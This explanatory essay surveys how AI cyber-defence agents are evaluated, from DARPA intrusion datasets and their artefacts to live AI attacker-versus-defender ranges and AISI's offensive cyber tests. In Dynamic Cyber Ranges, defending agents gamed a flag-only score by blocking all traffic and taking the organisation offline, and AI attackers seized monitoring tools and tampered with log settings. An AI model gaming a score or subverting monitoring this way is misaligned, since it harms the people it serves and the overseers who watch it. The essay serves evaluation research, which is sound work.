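Giveaways in the data are harder to spot than giveaways in a prompt. The classic case dates from 1998 and 1999, when MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to a presentation by Lippmann (1999), real traffic contained private emails and passwords and was too difficult to clean, and mixing attacks into it would introduce artefacts, or traces of how the data were made. The laboratory therefore generated both the attacks and the normal traffic on a private network.

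The result was a fictional Air Force base called Eyrie. According to Lippmann, Haines and colleagues (2000), in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, programs simulated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to other machines. The 1999 version contained more than 200 attacks of 58 types in five weeks of traffic. More than 90 sites downloaded at least part of the 1998 set. According to KDnuggets (2007), the 1998 traffic was also the source of the KDD Cup '99 dataset. A reworked version of KDD Cup '99 became the most studied dataset in the field.

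In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, McHugh (2000) objected that the laboratory had published no evidence that its artificial traffic would cause the same false alarms as real traffic. The real internet is full of what network researchers call "crud", such as malformed packets and sudden floods of messages from badly written software, and much of it looks like an attack. The simulation apparently left it out. It also had little traffic, averaging between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four training days McHugh examined, compared with about 500 for a university building with around 100 workstations. Almost all the attacks that went beyond scanning hit a handful of machines, so a participant could have reduced false alarms by ignoring the others.

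McHugh worked from published documents and left open whether these faults had affected the results. Lippmann and colleagues defended the traffic level, saying it was similar to what they had measured on a small Air Force base in 1998. This addresses the complaint about volume but not the one about false alarms.

### One byte of each packet

Mahoney and Chan (2003) demonstrated in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that the faults affected the results. They used a detector that "could not possibly work". It reads one byte of each packet requesting a connection to the base, records which values occur during a week without attacks, and then raises an alarm at any new value.

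The best version read the third part of the sender's internet address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, while the top four systems in the official evaluation had caught between 40% and 55%. When Mahoney and Chan mixed in an equal duration of real traffic from a university server, the same version caught none of the attacks.

Another version read the "time to live", a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets eventually expire. It caught 24 attacks with four false alarms. According to KDnuggets, attack packets had values of 126 or 253, while almost all harmless packets had 127 or 254. Mahoney and Chan believe the values differed because the laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines. The counter identified the machine that made the packet, which is unrelated to whether the packet is dangerous.

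The comparison with the university server shows how uniform the simulated background was:

| Feature of incoming traffic | Different values, simulated base | Different values, real server |
|---|---|---|
| Sender's address | 29 | 24,924 |
| Time to live | 9 | 177 |
| Window size (how much data the sender can accept) | 7 | 523 |
| Browser or other program named in web requests | 5 | 807 |

This uniformity is what makes thin or scripted benign activity so helpful to a detector. Mahoney and Chan's more serious detectors give a new value the score

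t × n / r

where t is the time since the last new value, n the number of training examples and r the number of different values among them. For addresses, n/r is 50,650 / 29 ≈ 1,750 in the simulation and 210,297 / 24,924 ≈ 8.4 on the real server. With the same t, an unfamiliar address therefore looks about 200 times as suspicious in the simulation. On the real server, 53% of addresses appeared only in the second half of the data, so an unfamiliar address was an everyday event.

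The same thing can happen with the records of users and administrators. In the invented intrusion, the attacker creates an account. If the scripted administrators never create any, a defending agent only has to find the one record of a new account, and it will look very skilled for doing something easy. On the Swedish range, adding simulated users roughly doubled the rate of false alerts.

The university server was only one machine, and its traffic was mostly three years newer than the simulation, so some of the differences in the table aren't due to scripting. Mixing real and simulated traffic is also an imperfect remedy. All the laboratory's attacks remain in the simulated part, so a detector that could recognise real packets could dismiss 45% of the connection requests without checking them for attacks. Still, the five more serious detectors also caught fewer attacks in the mixed traffic,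 and the reasons for their remaining detections made more sense.

### Later datasets, similar errors

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity designed CIC-IDS2017 partly to avoid the weaknesses of older datasets. It contains more than 2.8 million flows, each summarising one network connection. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, re-examined the original traffic and found that 25.9% of the flows were meaningless. The program that produced them treated a connection as closed as soon as one side signalled that it had finished sending, then counted the last few packets as a new connection with the same label.

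The labelling was also flawed, because any connection between an attacker and a victim during the attack counted as malicious, even if it failed. In the botnet portion, infected machines tried to contact their controller, which rejected two-thirds of the attempts. A classifier trained on these data learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet traffic.

After Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the dataset, the classifier's F1 score on botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. The errors had made the task harder, so accidental information doesn't always raise the defender's score. Overall accuracy didn't reveal the problem. It was 99% before and after the repair, because harmless traffic and a few very common attacks dominate the average. Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, later examined the dataset's 2018 successor.

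The time-to-live giveaway also recurred in UNSW-NB15, a dataset from 2015. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) found questionable design choices in all seven popular datasets it inspected. In UNSW-NB15, the time to live and the network protocol are enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy.

The attacks in the 2018 Canadian dataset took place in short periods, so a program that is given the time of each flow can learn when to expect attacks. Flood and colleagues reran CADE, a method for recognising unfamiliar kinds of attack. On one kind, its F1 score was 0.9999 with the timestamps and 0.05 without them. On a corrected version of the dataset, it scored 0.996 without timestamps, so the method may be sound, but the original experiment could not show that.

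Data this uniform cannot show whether a sophisticated detector is better than a simple one: in CIC-IDS2017, all attempts to overload a server request the same web page, and 97% of the server's replies are within 1% of the same size. Flood and colleagues matched the accuracy of LUCID, a neural network for detecting these attacks, with a much simpler method that used three measurements instead of 100. Their result weakens the argument, sometimes made in defense of artificial data, that the ranking is fair because every method faces the same flaws.

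Users of the data rarely find such problems because they rarely look for them. Almost none of the 38 papers that Flood and colleagues reviewed showed signs that the researchers had checked the original traffic. The shortage of alternative datasets contributes to this. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) describes scarce data as a long-recognised obstacle in this research.

### Recordings that a model may remember

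A language model may have read the test data during training. Public attack recordings are useful to evaluators because anyone can check them, but companies can also train models on them and on articles explaining them. This probably explains why some models could answer many of the Splunk competition's questions without the logs.

The Cyber Defense Benchmark changes the times and names in its public recordings, which only partly prevents a model from using what it remembers of them. A model that remembers what a particular account did at 14:32 can't use that memory once the account has another name and the event happens at 09:10 on a different day. But the order of the attacker's steps and most of the text of its commands have to stay the same, or the recording would no longer show the same attack. A model could still recognise the sequence and know what to search for next.

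Some of that knowledge is legitimate, since a human analyst who has studied password theft also knows which commands to look for. The problem starts when the model can recall this particular recording. To estimate how much that helps, an evaluator can run the same hunt once with the original names and once with the disguised ones, or ask the model for answers without giving it the logs. Scores in this benchmark were so low that memory can't have helped much overall.

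Disguising a recording can itself tip the defender off. If the program replaces a user's name in the login records but leaves it in a file path, the mismatch shows that the record was edited. Shifting an administrator's working day to three in the morning instead makes a harmless event look malicious.

### Attack logs written by a language model

An evaluator can avoid old recordings by having a model write new logs. In May 2026 Microsoft described how language models can produce attack logs without anyone staging an attack. The model receives an ATT&CK technique and a description of what the attacker did, and writes log entries with fields such as the program's name, its parent process (the program that started it) and the full command. In the more successful of the two main methods, one agent writes the entries, a second criticises them and a third proposes improvements, over several rounds.

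To judge realism, Microsoft compared the synthetic logs with logs from staged attacks. A separate language model measured recall, the share of expected entries that had a counterpart in the synthetic log. It checked whether entries agreed on program name, parent process and the meaning of the command. The format could differ, so an entry with "forfiles.exe" could match a real one that gave the program's full path.

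That is a reasonable way to check whether the log records the right events, but a defending agent also sees how the entries are written. If an evaluator inserted such entries into real background logs that give every program's full location, an agent could find the whole attack by searching for short names, just as the one-byte detector used the time to live. Microsoft acknowledges that the logs from its three-agent method still differ noticeably from real ones, especially in file locations, command details and service names, and that this limits their use for testing detection.

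Recall also doesn't penalize extra entries. If a real attack left ten entries and the model writes 1,000, ten of which match, recall is 100%. One of Microsoft's three comparison sets, the Security Datasets Project, appears to be the same public collection that the Cyber Defense Benchmark uses, so the model may have been trained on some of the logs it was supposed to imitate. This is probably less of a problem for Microsoft's own staged campaigns, which are also in the comparison.

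Microsoft wants synthetic logs mainly to help staff write detection rules faster, and presents them as an addition to laboratory attacks, not a full replacement. A log with the right meaning may be good enough for a first draft of a rule, but before using one to test a defending agent, an evaluator would need to know whether a simple program can tell the synthetic entries from real ones. Microsoft has also tried training a model with penalties for text that doesn't match the real log exactly. Early results were promising, but the method needs far more labelled data.

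### The Locked Shields rehearsal

People can supply the variety that scripts lack. Locked Shields is an annual exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, in which teams defend a fictional country's networks, each with more than 140 machines, against a human red team. In *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation*, Dijk, Melella and colleagues (2025) published LSPR24, a labelled dataset from the rehearsal for the 2024 exercise. It covers 31.6 hours and contains 20 million network flows, along with logs from the machines.

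Suricata, a widely used rule-based detector, raised many alerts when no attack was under way. Dijk and colleagues take this as a sign that defenders need better detectors. The false alerts are also encouraging for the quality of the data, since the background traffic was varied enough to cause mistakes, as real traffic does. However, poorly chosen rules could have caused some of them.

The LSPR24 data contain about 13,000 internet addresses, of which 372 are linked to the red team. An agent trained on one part of the recording could learn those 372 addresses and recognise them in the rest. Attacks are also far more frequent than in ordinary life. Dijk and colleagues point out that real intruders are subtler than exercise red teams and use a wider range of strategies. An agent that does well on LSPR24 has coped with realistic noise, but it may still fail against a patient opponent.

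### Checks that expose a giveaway

The simplest check is to run the test without an attack and keep the prompt the same. An agent that still reports an intrusion was relying on the prompt, at least in part. Such runs also measure false alarms, but it takes many of them to show that the rate is low. If an agent raises no false alarms in n independent harmless cases, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). AuditBench's main alert task had 145 harmless cases, so even a perfect record would only have shown that the rate was below about 2%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless cases.

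A second check is how well a trivial classifier can tell attacks from harmless cases. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023), in *Castles Built on Sand*, tried this on 17 security datasets. Their classifier makes one comparison per measurement, such as whether a connection lasted longer than two seconds, and averages the answers. They scored it by the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless case, so guessing gives 0.5. On a large collection of Canadian datasets, it scored 0.97 for password guessing and 0.98 for botnet traffic, even after they removed known giveaways such as addresses.

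A high score for a trivial classifier is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove a fault. Password guessing produces many similar connections, and a simple rule may be the right way to catch it. The evaluator has to check whether the measurement that gives the attack away is related to how the attack works. A low score doesn't rule out a fault either. The trivial classifier did no better than guessing on CTU-13, a botnet dataset, but only nine measurements were left after the cleaning, and they may not contain enough information for any detector.

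The third check is to use attacks the defender has never seen. In the 1998 Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, the detection rate for two kinds of attack (overloading a service and breaking in from outside) was roughly 80% for attacks in the training data and below 25% for new ones. For a language model, a new attack is one recorded after its training data ended.

Testing with new attacks won't expose every giveaway, though. Of the 58 attack types in the 1999 test weeks, 40 were new, and the one-byte detector had not trained on any attacks. It still caught 45%, because the new attacks came from the same simulation as the old ones. To expose that kind of flaw, an evaluator also has to change the background, as Mahoney and Chan did with their university traffic.

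## What changes when the defender can act during the attack?

A stored log stays the same whatever a defending agent does with it. In a live contest, the agent can query a machine, disconnect it or set up a decoy while the intruder is still active, and each action affects what the agent sees next. In the invented intrusion, isolating the clerk's laptop would stop the intruder from using it, but the laptop might stop sending its logs. The intruder can also interfere, by reading the log store or switching off a sensor. In POMDP terms, the state s now includes the condition of the monitoring, which both sides can change.

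### The block that silenced a machine

Nyberg and colleagues ran into this problem on the Swedish range. To isolate a machine, their agents blocked traffic between it and other parts of the network. The first version of the block also stopped the machine from sending alerts to the central store, so an agent that isolated a suspicious machine could no longer see its alerts. The researchers corrected this, and the dataset they published, *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* (Sommestad, 2026), marks the affected episodes.

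Actions could also fail. The monitoring system sometimes dropped a command because its queue was full, but the agent's database still listed the machine as blocked or shut down. In early runs, simulated users switched machines back on after an agent had shut them down, as real staff might, until the researchers removed that ability.

The researchers left the attacker's starting machine unmonitored by mistake and did not notice until the evaluation was over. The agents could neither see this machine nor act on it, so even a perfect agent could not have driven the attacker out. They had trained under an easier rule, in a simulator where a defender could shut the attacker out completely. Real networks also have machines without EDR, but a human team would probably know that such a machine existed. The agents built their inventory from the monitoring software's reports, so the machine was missing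 from it.

The range also protected the defender by keeping both sides' agents out of the part of the network with the log server. Sommestad notes that the researchers did this to keep the logging undisturbed. A test with this rule cannot show whether a defender would protect its own monitoring.

False alarms do more harm in a live contest, because responding to one uses up a turn. For the agent trained on error-free reports, losses from intrusions also rose when users were present, from 816 to 1,435 against the more direct attacker. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker gained time while the agent dealt with harmless events.

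For a number of rounds, a fault also left the attacker almost harmless, and the team assumed that their agents were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when the policy that did nothing performed very well. After that, they began each day with an undefended attack to check that the attacker worked.

### Horizon3.ai's test of a commercial product

The Swedish range used open-source monitoring that follows its operator's rules, whereas leading commercial EDR products also make their own decisions. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) tested defending agents on one such product, Microsoft Defender XDR. Both researchers work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attacker in the test.

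Their lab has eight machines, seven running Windows and one running Linux. The machines belong to three Windows domains, and NodeZero has to steal passwords in one domain to reach another. A controller program first runs an attack on the lab with its baseline settings, and then the loop begins:

1. The defending agent receives a list of available settings and the data from the last attack, and proposes changes.
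2. The controller applies the changes and waits for the machines to restart.
3. NodeZero attacks the lab again, which takes one to two hours.
4. The controller collects NodeZero's records, Defender's data and the logs of individual machines, and matches them event by event.
5. From the combined data, it rebuilds a graph of the attack, compares the round with the previous one and passes the graph to the agent.

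The agent therefore acts only between attacks, when it chooses settings. During an attack, only Defender's own automation responds, for instance by blocking a user account's connections to other machines.

The attack graph gives the agent information that Defender alone could not supply. NodeZero's records show which password thefts succeeded, which stolen passwords the attacker then used, and how many machines they gave it access to. These would be magic observations for an agent that had to notice an intruder. They are easier to justify when the task is to improve settings, because a company that hires penetration testers also gets a report on how they broke in. But the agent then faces the same attack tool again, whereas a company's next real intruder may work differently. A good score would show mainly that the agent can close the gaps NodeZero uses.

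The agent can change 26 settings, most of which can block an activity, only log it, or be off. It has a budget of 0.66 per round for these changes. Switching a setting from off to blocking uses 0.33, while switching from logging to blocking uses 0.20. The difference is modelled on Microsoft's advice to log an activity for 30 days before blocking it, because a new block may stop legitimate software.

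Prinos and Brush compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco, in four pairs of trials. Each pair shared a baseline attack. In six of the eight trials, the models chose the same three settings. Two of these protect passwords in the memory of the Windows login process, and the third restricts commands sent through common remote-administration tools.

| Pair and model | Attack events prevented, baseline → last round | Blocks by Defender's automation, baseline → last round |
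|---|---|---|
| 1, Claude | 2.6% → 0.8% | 991 → 305 |
| 1, Cisco | 2.6% → 15.4% | 991 → 303 |
| 2, Claude | 0.0% → 10.3% | 111 → 387 |
| 2, Cisco | 0.0% → 0.0% | 111 → 86 |
| 3, Claude | 2.9% → 2.3% | 2 → 2 |
| 3, Cisco | 2.9% → 2.9% | 2 → 12 |
| 4, Claude | 3.2% → 2.2% | 71 → 34 |
| 4, Cisco | 3.2% → 3.8% | 71 → 924 |

The share of prevented events rose in three trials, fell in three and stayed the same in two, so there is no reason to think that either model reliably improved the defence. In the last trial, the automation's blocks rose from 71 to 924 even though the Cisco model did not switch on any protection. The number of blocks alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a model defended.

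### Three lessons about measurement

Microsoft designed Defender's telemetry for analysts, who don't want to read the same message repeatedly. For the blocking rules in this test, Defender reports each process at most once an hour, with the time of its first event. The password rule produced 55 events during 370 attempted password thefts, but most came from ordinary Windows processes, so the real success rate was probably lower than the 15% these counts suggest. The rule against remote commands produced 47 events for 66 attempts, mainly from processes that NodeZero had started, and hourly reporting may have hidden further blocks. Neither rule recorded a block within a minute of a matching attack step.

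Prinos and Brush therefore recommend checking the product's data against the attacker's. NodeZero recorded 15 actions that the product had apparently stopped, and Defender's data had no matching block for two of them. The advice benefits a company that sells an automated attacker, but it is sound, and an evaluator could follow it with any attack tool that keeps good records.

The second lesson is to measure the agent's effect separately from the product's. Across all rounds with Claude, rules that the agent had switched on made 30 of 1,624 blocks (1.8%). With the Cisco model, they made 21 of 3,134 (0.7%). Defender's automation made the rest, so crediting every block to the agent would have greatly overstated its share.

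Counting blocks separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because one early block can make hundreds of later ones unnecessary. If a rule stops the theft of an administrator's password, the automation never has to block that administrator's account on other machines. Switching the automation off would isolate the agent's effect, but full automation is the default, so the test would then represent an unusual organisation. Prinos and Brush prefer to report both contributions side by side and to switch off individual components in separate runs.

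Third, the product's behaviour changes between runs. On 18 May 2026, Defender's automation blocked the attacker's account 111 times in a baseline attack. Two days later, in the same lab with the same settings, it did so 991 times and used kinds of block that had not appeared before. Some of the variation came from the test itself. Unresolved alerts from earlier attacks raised the machines' risk scores, and in early trials Defender then stopped new attacks before they produced useful data. The researchers started clearing this history between runs, with a fuller clean-up after the second pair.

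The automation blocked essentially one account, the one through which NodeZero first entered, but not the administrator accounts that NodeZero used later. A different starting account might have changed the results. With this much drift, a before-and-after comparison cannot show what an agent achieved, so an evaluator would also need runs without the agent, spread over the same days.

### Administrator rights and a head start

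*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) had language models attack and defend at the same time. The attacking agent, Claude Opus 4.6, received the addresses of the machines it could reach from outside and had to discover everything else. The defending agent had a plan of the network, administrator passwords for every machine and access to the monitoring tools. On the larger ranges, it also had a 30-minute head start. A real team would also know its own network, but it would not get 30 minutes' warning of an attack.

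The first experiments used two smaller test networks, where the attacker had an hour to capture "flags", markers planted on the target machines. With no defender, it captured all 6 flags on a network of 6 machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30. A defending agent on a single machine made little difference on the larger network, where the attacker still captured between 18 and 21. The attacker captured none when one agent had full control of all machines or when each machine had its own agent.

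On the larger network, the agents got this result by setting the firewalls to reject all traffic, which made every server unreachable. The score counted only captured flags, so there was no penalty for taking the organisation offline. The Swedish range deducts points for shutdowns and isolations, so the same strategy would have scored very badly there.

The researchers then ran tests on two professional ranges from the company CYBER RANGES. One models a technology company with about 20 machines, and the other models a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15. On the second range, a defending agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker gained no machines in almost seven hours. Without a defender, it had eventually gained 16, including some outside the network's original plan.

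A much smaller defending model, alias2-mini, also lost no machines there, but it had little to do with the result. It put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the organisations' firewalls, and it watched the internal network while the attack took place on the outward-facing one. Existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts held the attacker off for the 4 hours and 39 minutes of the run. Without a defender, the attacker had gained only three machines in its first session, which was about as long, and needed about 48 hours in total to gain all 16. Comparing the final totals would therefore make the small model seem responsible for protection that came mostly from the network itself.

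### An attacker in the log store

On the technology company's range, the undefended attacker took over 11 machines in just over four hours. Against a defending agent running on Opus 4.6, it took over six in 12 hours. The defending agent changed the passwords throughout the Windows domain and blocked the attacker's address. But it left the default passwords on two of its own tools, Wazuh, which collects logs and alerts, and Velociraptor, which can search machines and run commands on them.

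The attacker logged in to Wazuh with the default password and searched the stored logs. The logs included the commands the defending agent had used to change the passwords, with the new passwords in plain text. The attacker took a new administrator password from the logs and used it to copy the password data of every account in the domain.

The defending agent had thus created evidence that its opponent could use. Detailed command logs help an analyst reconstruct an attack, but anyone who can read them may also learn what the defenders know and what they have changed. In the CISA exercise, the red team had a similar advantage because it read the SOC's email. A test that gives the defending agent a private, read-only copy of the logs leaves out both this risk and the work of protecting the log store.

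Another leak came from the test setup. In one run, both agents worked from the same management machine, where the attacker found the file with the defending agent's instructions. The file contained administrator passwords, which the attacker used to get around the defence. A careless organisation might expose such a file too, but here the attacker found it only because the agents shared a machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then moved them to separate machines.

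The defenders also had an easier task than it may seem. The attacker had instructions to be stealthy, but it scanned widely and guessed thousands of passwords, which set off many alerts. Each condition had only one or two runs on the professional ranges, so chance could explain much of the difference between conditions.

### Does a larger defending model help?

Many of the same researchers returned to the two professional ranges in June 2026. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether an AI attacker could imitate known hacking groups. They also compared two defending models, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, which has about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Opus 4.6 played the attacker in all 20 runs, imitating each of five groups once against each defending model on each range.

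Both sides had much the same information as before. The attacker received an entry point and a description of the group's methods. The defending agent had access to logs and alerts, and it got a 30-minute head start. The attacker won all ten runs on the technology company's range and none on the other, although in one run there it took over two machines after the defending agent's session had ended.

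Two ranges are too few to support Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that the layout of the network decided the outcome, rather than the imitated group or the size of the defending model. The technology company's network was less divided, but it also had factory passwords on its security tools, while the other range had strong passwords at its edge. The researchers themselves identify changing the passwords on security tools as the most effective defensive action.

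The models also differed in ways that the count of wins doesn't show. On the technology company's range, the attacker took an average of 4.6 machines from Opus 4.6 and 9.8 from alias2-mini, mostly because the smaller model failed to change the factory passwords. An organisation that loses two machines is much better off than one that loses twelve, even if the researchers score both as defeats. The exact averages are uncertain because each model had only five runs on that range. The researchers declare no competing interests, although several of them work at Alias Robotics, which develops alias2-mini.

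Faster detection did not reliably lead to a better result. The quickest detection on either range took about eight minutes, but the defender in that run, alias2-mini, went on to lose all 12 machines. In another run, the Opus 4.6 defender never noticed the attacker and lost eight machines, and the attacker controlled the whole domain within 84 minutes. A test that measured only the time to the first alert would have ranked alias2-mini far above Opus 4.6 in these runs.

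In eight of the ten runs on the technology company's range, the attacker took over Velociraptor without being told to and used it to send its own commands. These commands looked like normal administration to a tool that monitors network traffic. One attacker searched more than 48,000 Wazuh alerts for account names and tampered with Wazuh's settings. The same factory passwords were available in every run, however, so the eight takeovers are weaker evidence than takeovers on eight different networks would be.

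### Keeping up with the attack in Ares

The security company Dreadnode built Ares, which runs teams of attacking and defending agents in a heavily modified version of the kind of lab that Horizon3.ai used. In a demonstration, the attackers started with five IP addresses. The defenders read Windows logs and alerts during the attack, with limits on time and the number of queries. They recommend responses but don't carry them out, so Ares tests investigation during an attack but not intervention.

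Dreadnode creates the answer key from the attack. Programs that follow fixed rules extract confirmed results from the attackers' tools, so a model's false claim that it controls a domain does not count. After the attack, software turns these results into a scheme for scoring the defenders. The defenders never see the attackers' records while investigating. An evaluator can still give them credit for finding a route that nobody predicted.

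The first defending team struggled with the amount of data and the pace. Two or three broad queries could return 200,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, and exceed its input limit. A leading model could also take two to three minutes to answer, a delay that would not matter if the defender were analysing a finished log. In the demonstration, however, the attackers took over the first domain in under seven minutes, enough time for two or three such answers.

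Dreadnode let the defending team rewrite its own instructions and tools over six rounds. The team's score on attacks not used in this process rose from 54% to 72%. One of the more useful changes was having a model predict the attacker's next step, so being a few minutes behind the attacker mattered less. The team had no new source of information, so it had earlier failed at least partly because it didn't use the information it already had.

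The demonstration also shows why a count of detected actions can overstate a defender's performance. Ares recorded that the defenders detected 91% of the attackers' actions. But the attackers got three of the four passwords by reading them where somebody had left them, such as in a user's description. The defenders saw signs of two of these thefts and classified them as ordinary file access and the start of a service. The attackers recovered the fourth password on their own computer, where the defenders had no telemetry.

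Ares can replay a recorded attack by sending the logs to the defending agents at their original pace. This lets Dreadnode change one thing about the defender and score it against the same attack. A live contest does not allow this because the attackers choose a different route each time. However, a replay cannot measure the effect of a defender's action. If the defending agent isolated a laptop at 14:32, the logs would still show the attacker using it at 14:33.

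### Can the gain from action be separated from the gain from information?

A defender who sees everything but can do nothing loses as many machines as no defender at all. Some actions, such as changing factory passwords, can help even if the defender has not noticed an intruder.

Let L(i, a) be the expected loss, where i is 1 if the defender has information about the attack and 0 if not, and a is 1 if it can act and 0 if not. The total gain then splits into two parts:

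L(0,0) − L(1,1) = [L(0,0) − L(0,1)] + [L(0,1) − L(1,1)]

The first bracket is the gain from acting without information about the attack, and the second is the further gain from having that information. Suppose an organisation loses 10 machines with no defender, 7 if an agent changes passwords and closes connections without seeing alerts, and 3 if the agent can see them. Acting without information saves 3 machines, and having the information saves 4 more.

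This split depends on whether the evaluator adds information or action first. If information comes first, it gets no credit, because L(1,0) equals L(0,0), and action gets credit for all 7 machines. Both orders are valid, so an evaluator can measure how much information is worth to a defender with a particular set of actions, but information has no single value that applies to every defender.

The comparisons in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* add the defending agent's view of the attack, its administrator rights and half an hour of preparation all at once, so the effect of each can't be separated. Some of the benefit clearly came from preparation. On the technology company's range, the small model alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours. But Opus 4.6 had already changed the domain's passwords, and it lost six machines instead of 11. Alias2-mini later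 locked itself out of its own machine.

*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the defender's information. In its test on Windows servers, the attacker and the defender take turns. The defending agent sees only system logs from the last minute and has to say whether an attack is under way. A third language model, the judge, scores the defender's evidence from 0 to 100. If the score is 75 or more, the attacker loses whatever it gained in that round and cannot repeat the blocked actions. This rule stays the same while the defender's information improves.

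| What the defending agent has | Successful attacks, adaptive attacker | Successful attacks, fixed script |
|---|---|---|
| Logs mixed with normal activity | 94% | 84% |
| Clean logs and four detection rules | 77% | 20% |
| The same, plus a description of the attacker's methods and a history of detections | 52% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs. Better information clearly helped the defender under this rule, but the first step both removes the noise and adds detection rules, so the table cannot show which mattered more. Clean logs also give the defender an advantage that no real SOC has.

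The response is also unrealistically good. The judge compares the defender's evidence with the attacker's actual commands, so a false alarm is unlikely to block anything. Blocking also never interrupts a legitimate service. A real defender would have to decide without the judge's check, and mistakes would cancel some of the gain from better information.

The adaptive attacker also has an unrealistic advantage. When the defender catches it, it learns from the judge's ruling what gave it away and can choose another method in the next round. Real intruders may notice that they have lost a connection, but they rarely learn which log entry exposed them. The fixed script gets no such feedback and cannot change its route, which probably explains much of the gap between the two columns. The same logs and rules therefore work much better against an attacker that repeats itself, and an evaluator who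 tested them only against a script would greatly overestimate them.

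## What does an attack test show when nobody is defending?

Many tests of attacking agents have no defending agent, so the attacker can keep trying until its time or budget runs out. These tests are cheaper than tests with a defender and easier to repeat, because no second agent changes the network from one run to the next. The best-known examples come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

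### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI originally wanted monitoring on its ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute was moving away from capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model has to find a hidden string on a vulnerable server, partly because they rarely include good defensive monitoring. Ghanem called an agent's ability to avoid a monitoring system "probably the first thing that I want to check", and wanted realistic defensive tools on the ranges to measure whether an agent set them off.

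The two ranges that AISI reported on in the spring of 2026 did not have such tools yet. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnets. Its designers arranged weaknesses into a chain of 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the other range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Both ranges start with the intruder already inside the network, so they leave out the phishing stage, at which Organization B caught CISA's red team.

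Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026. AISI soon tested a newer version of the model and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Model | The Last Ones, full solutions | Cooling Tower, full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None (average of 16 steps) | None |
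| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

Each version had ten attempts, so the rise from three solutions to six could be chance. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The first version got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could handle industrial equipment. Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing all of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

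AISI warns that these ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alert. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. It repeated the warning in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The missing penalty would matter even if somebody read the logs afterwards. A model with no reason to be quiet can scan every address and guess thousands of passwords, so the logs would make its attack look easier to catch than one by an intruder trying to hide.

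### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range so far. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

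Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes the set-up from AISI's technical report. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows domains, one each for the office, administration and research. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation for their most powerful accounts, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. The attacking agent starts on its own Linux machine, with network access but no account in any domain. It is given only its goal, which is to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research domain's built-in administrator.

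| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 completed runs because an infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. The models studied network protocols, Windows internals and cryptography, tested their own hypotheses, and built or repaired tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

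Zero Energy has automated endpoint protection, which can block malicious programs, but it has no SOC and no human or AI incident response. If the software blocked a tool, the model could try another one, and nobody would reset a password or disconnect a machine in the meantime.

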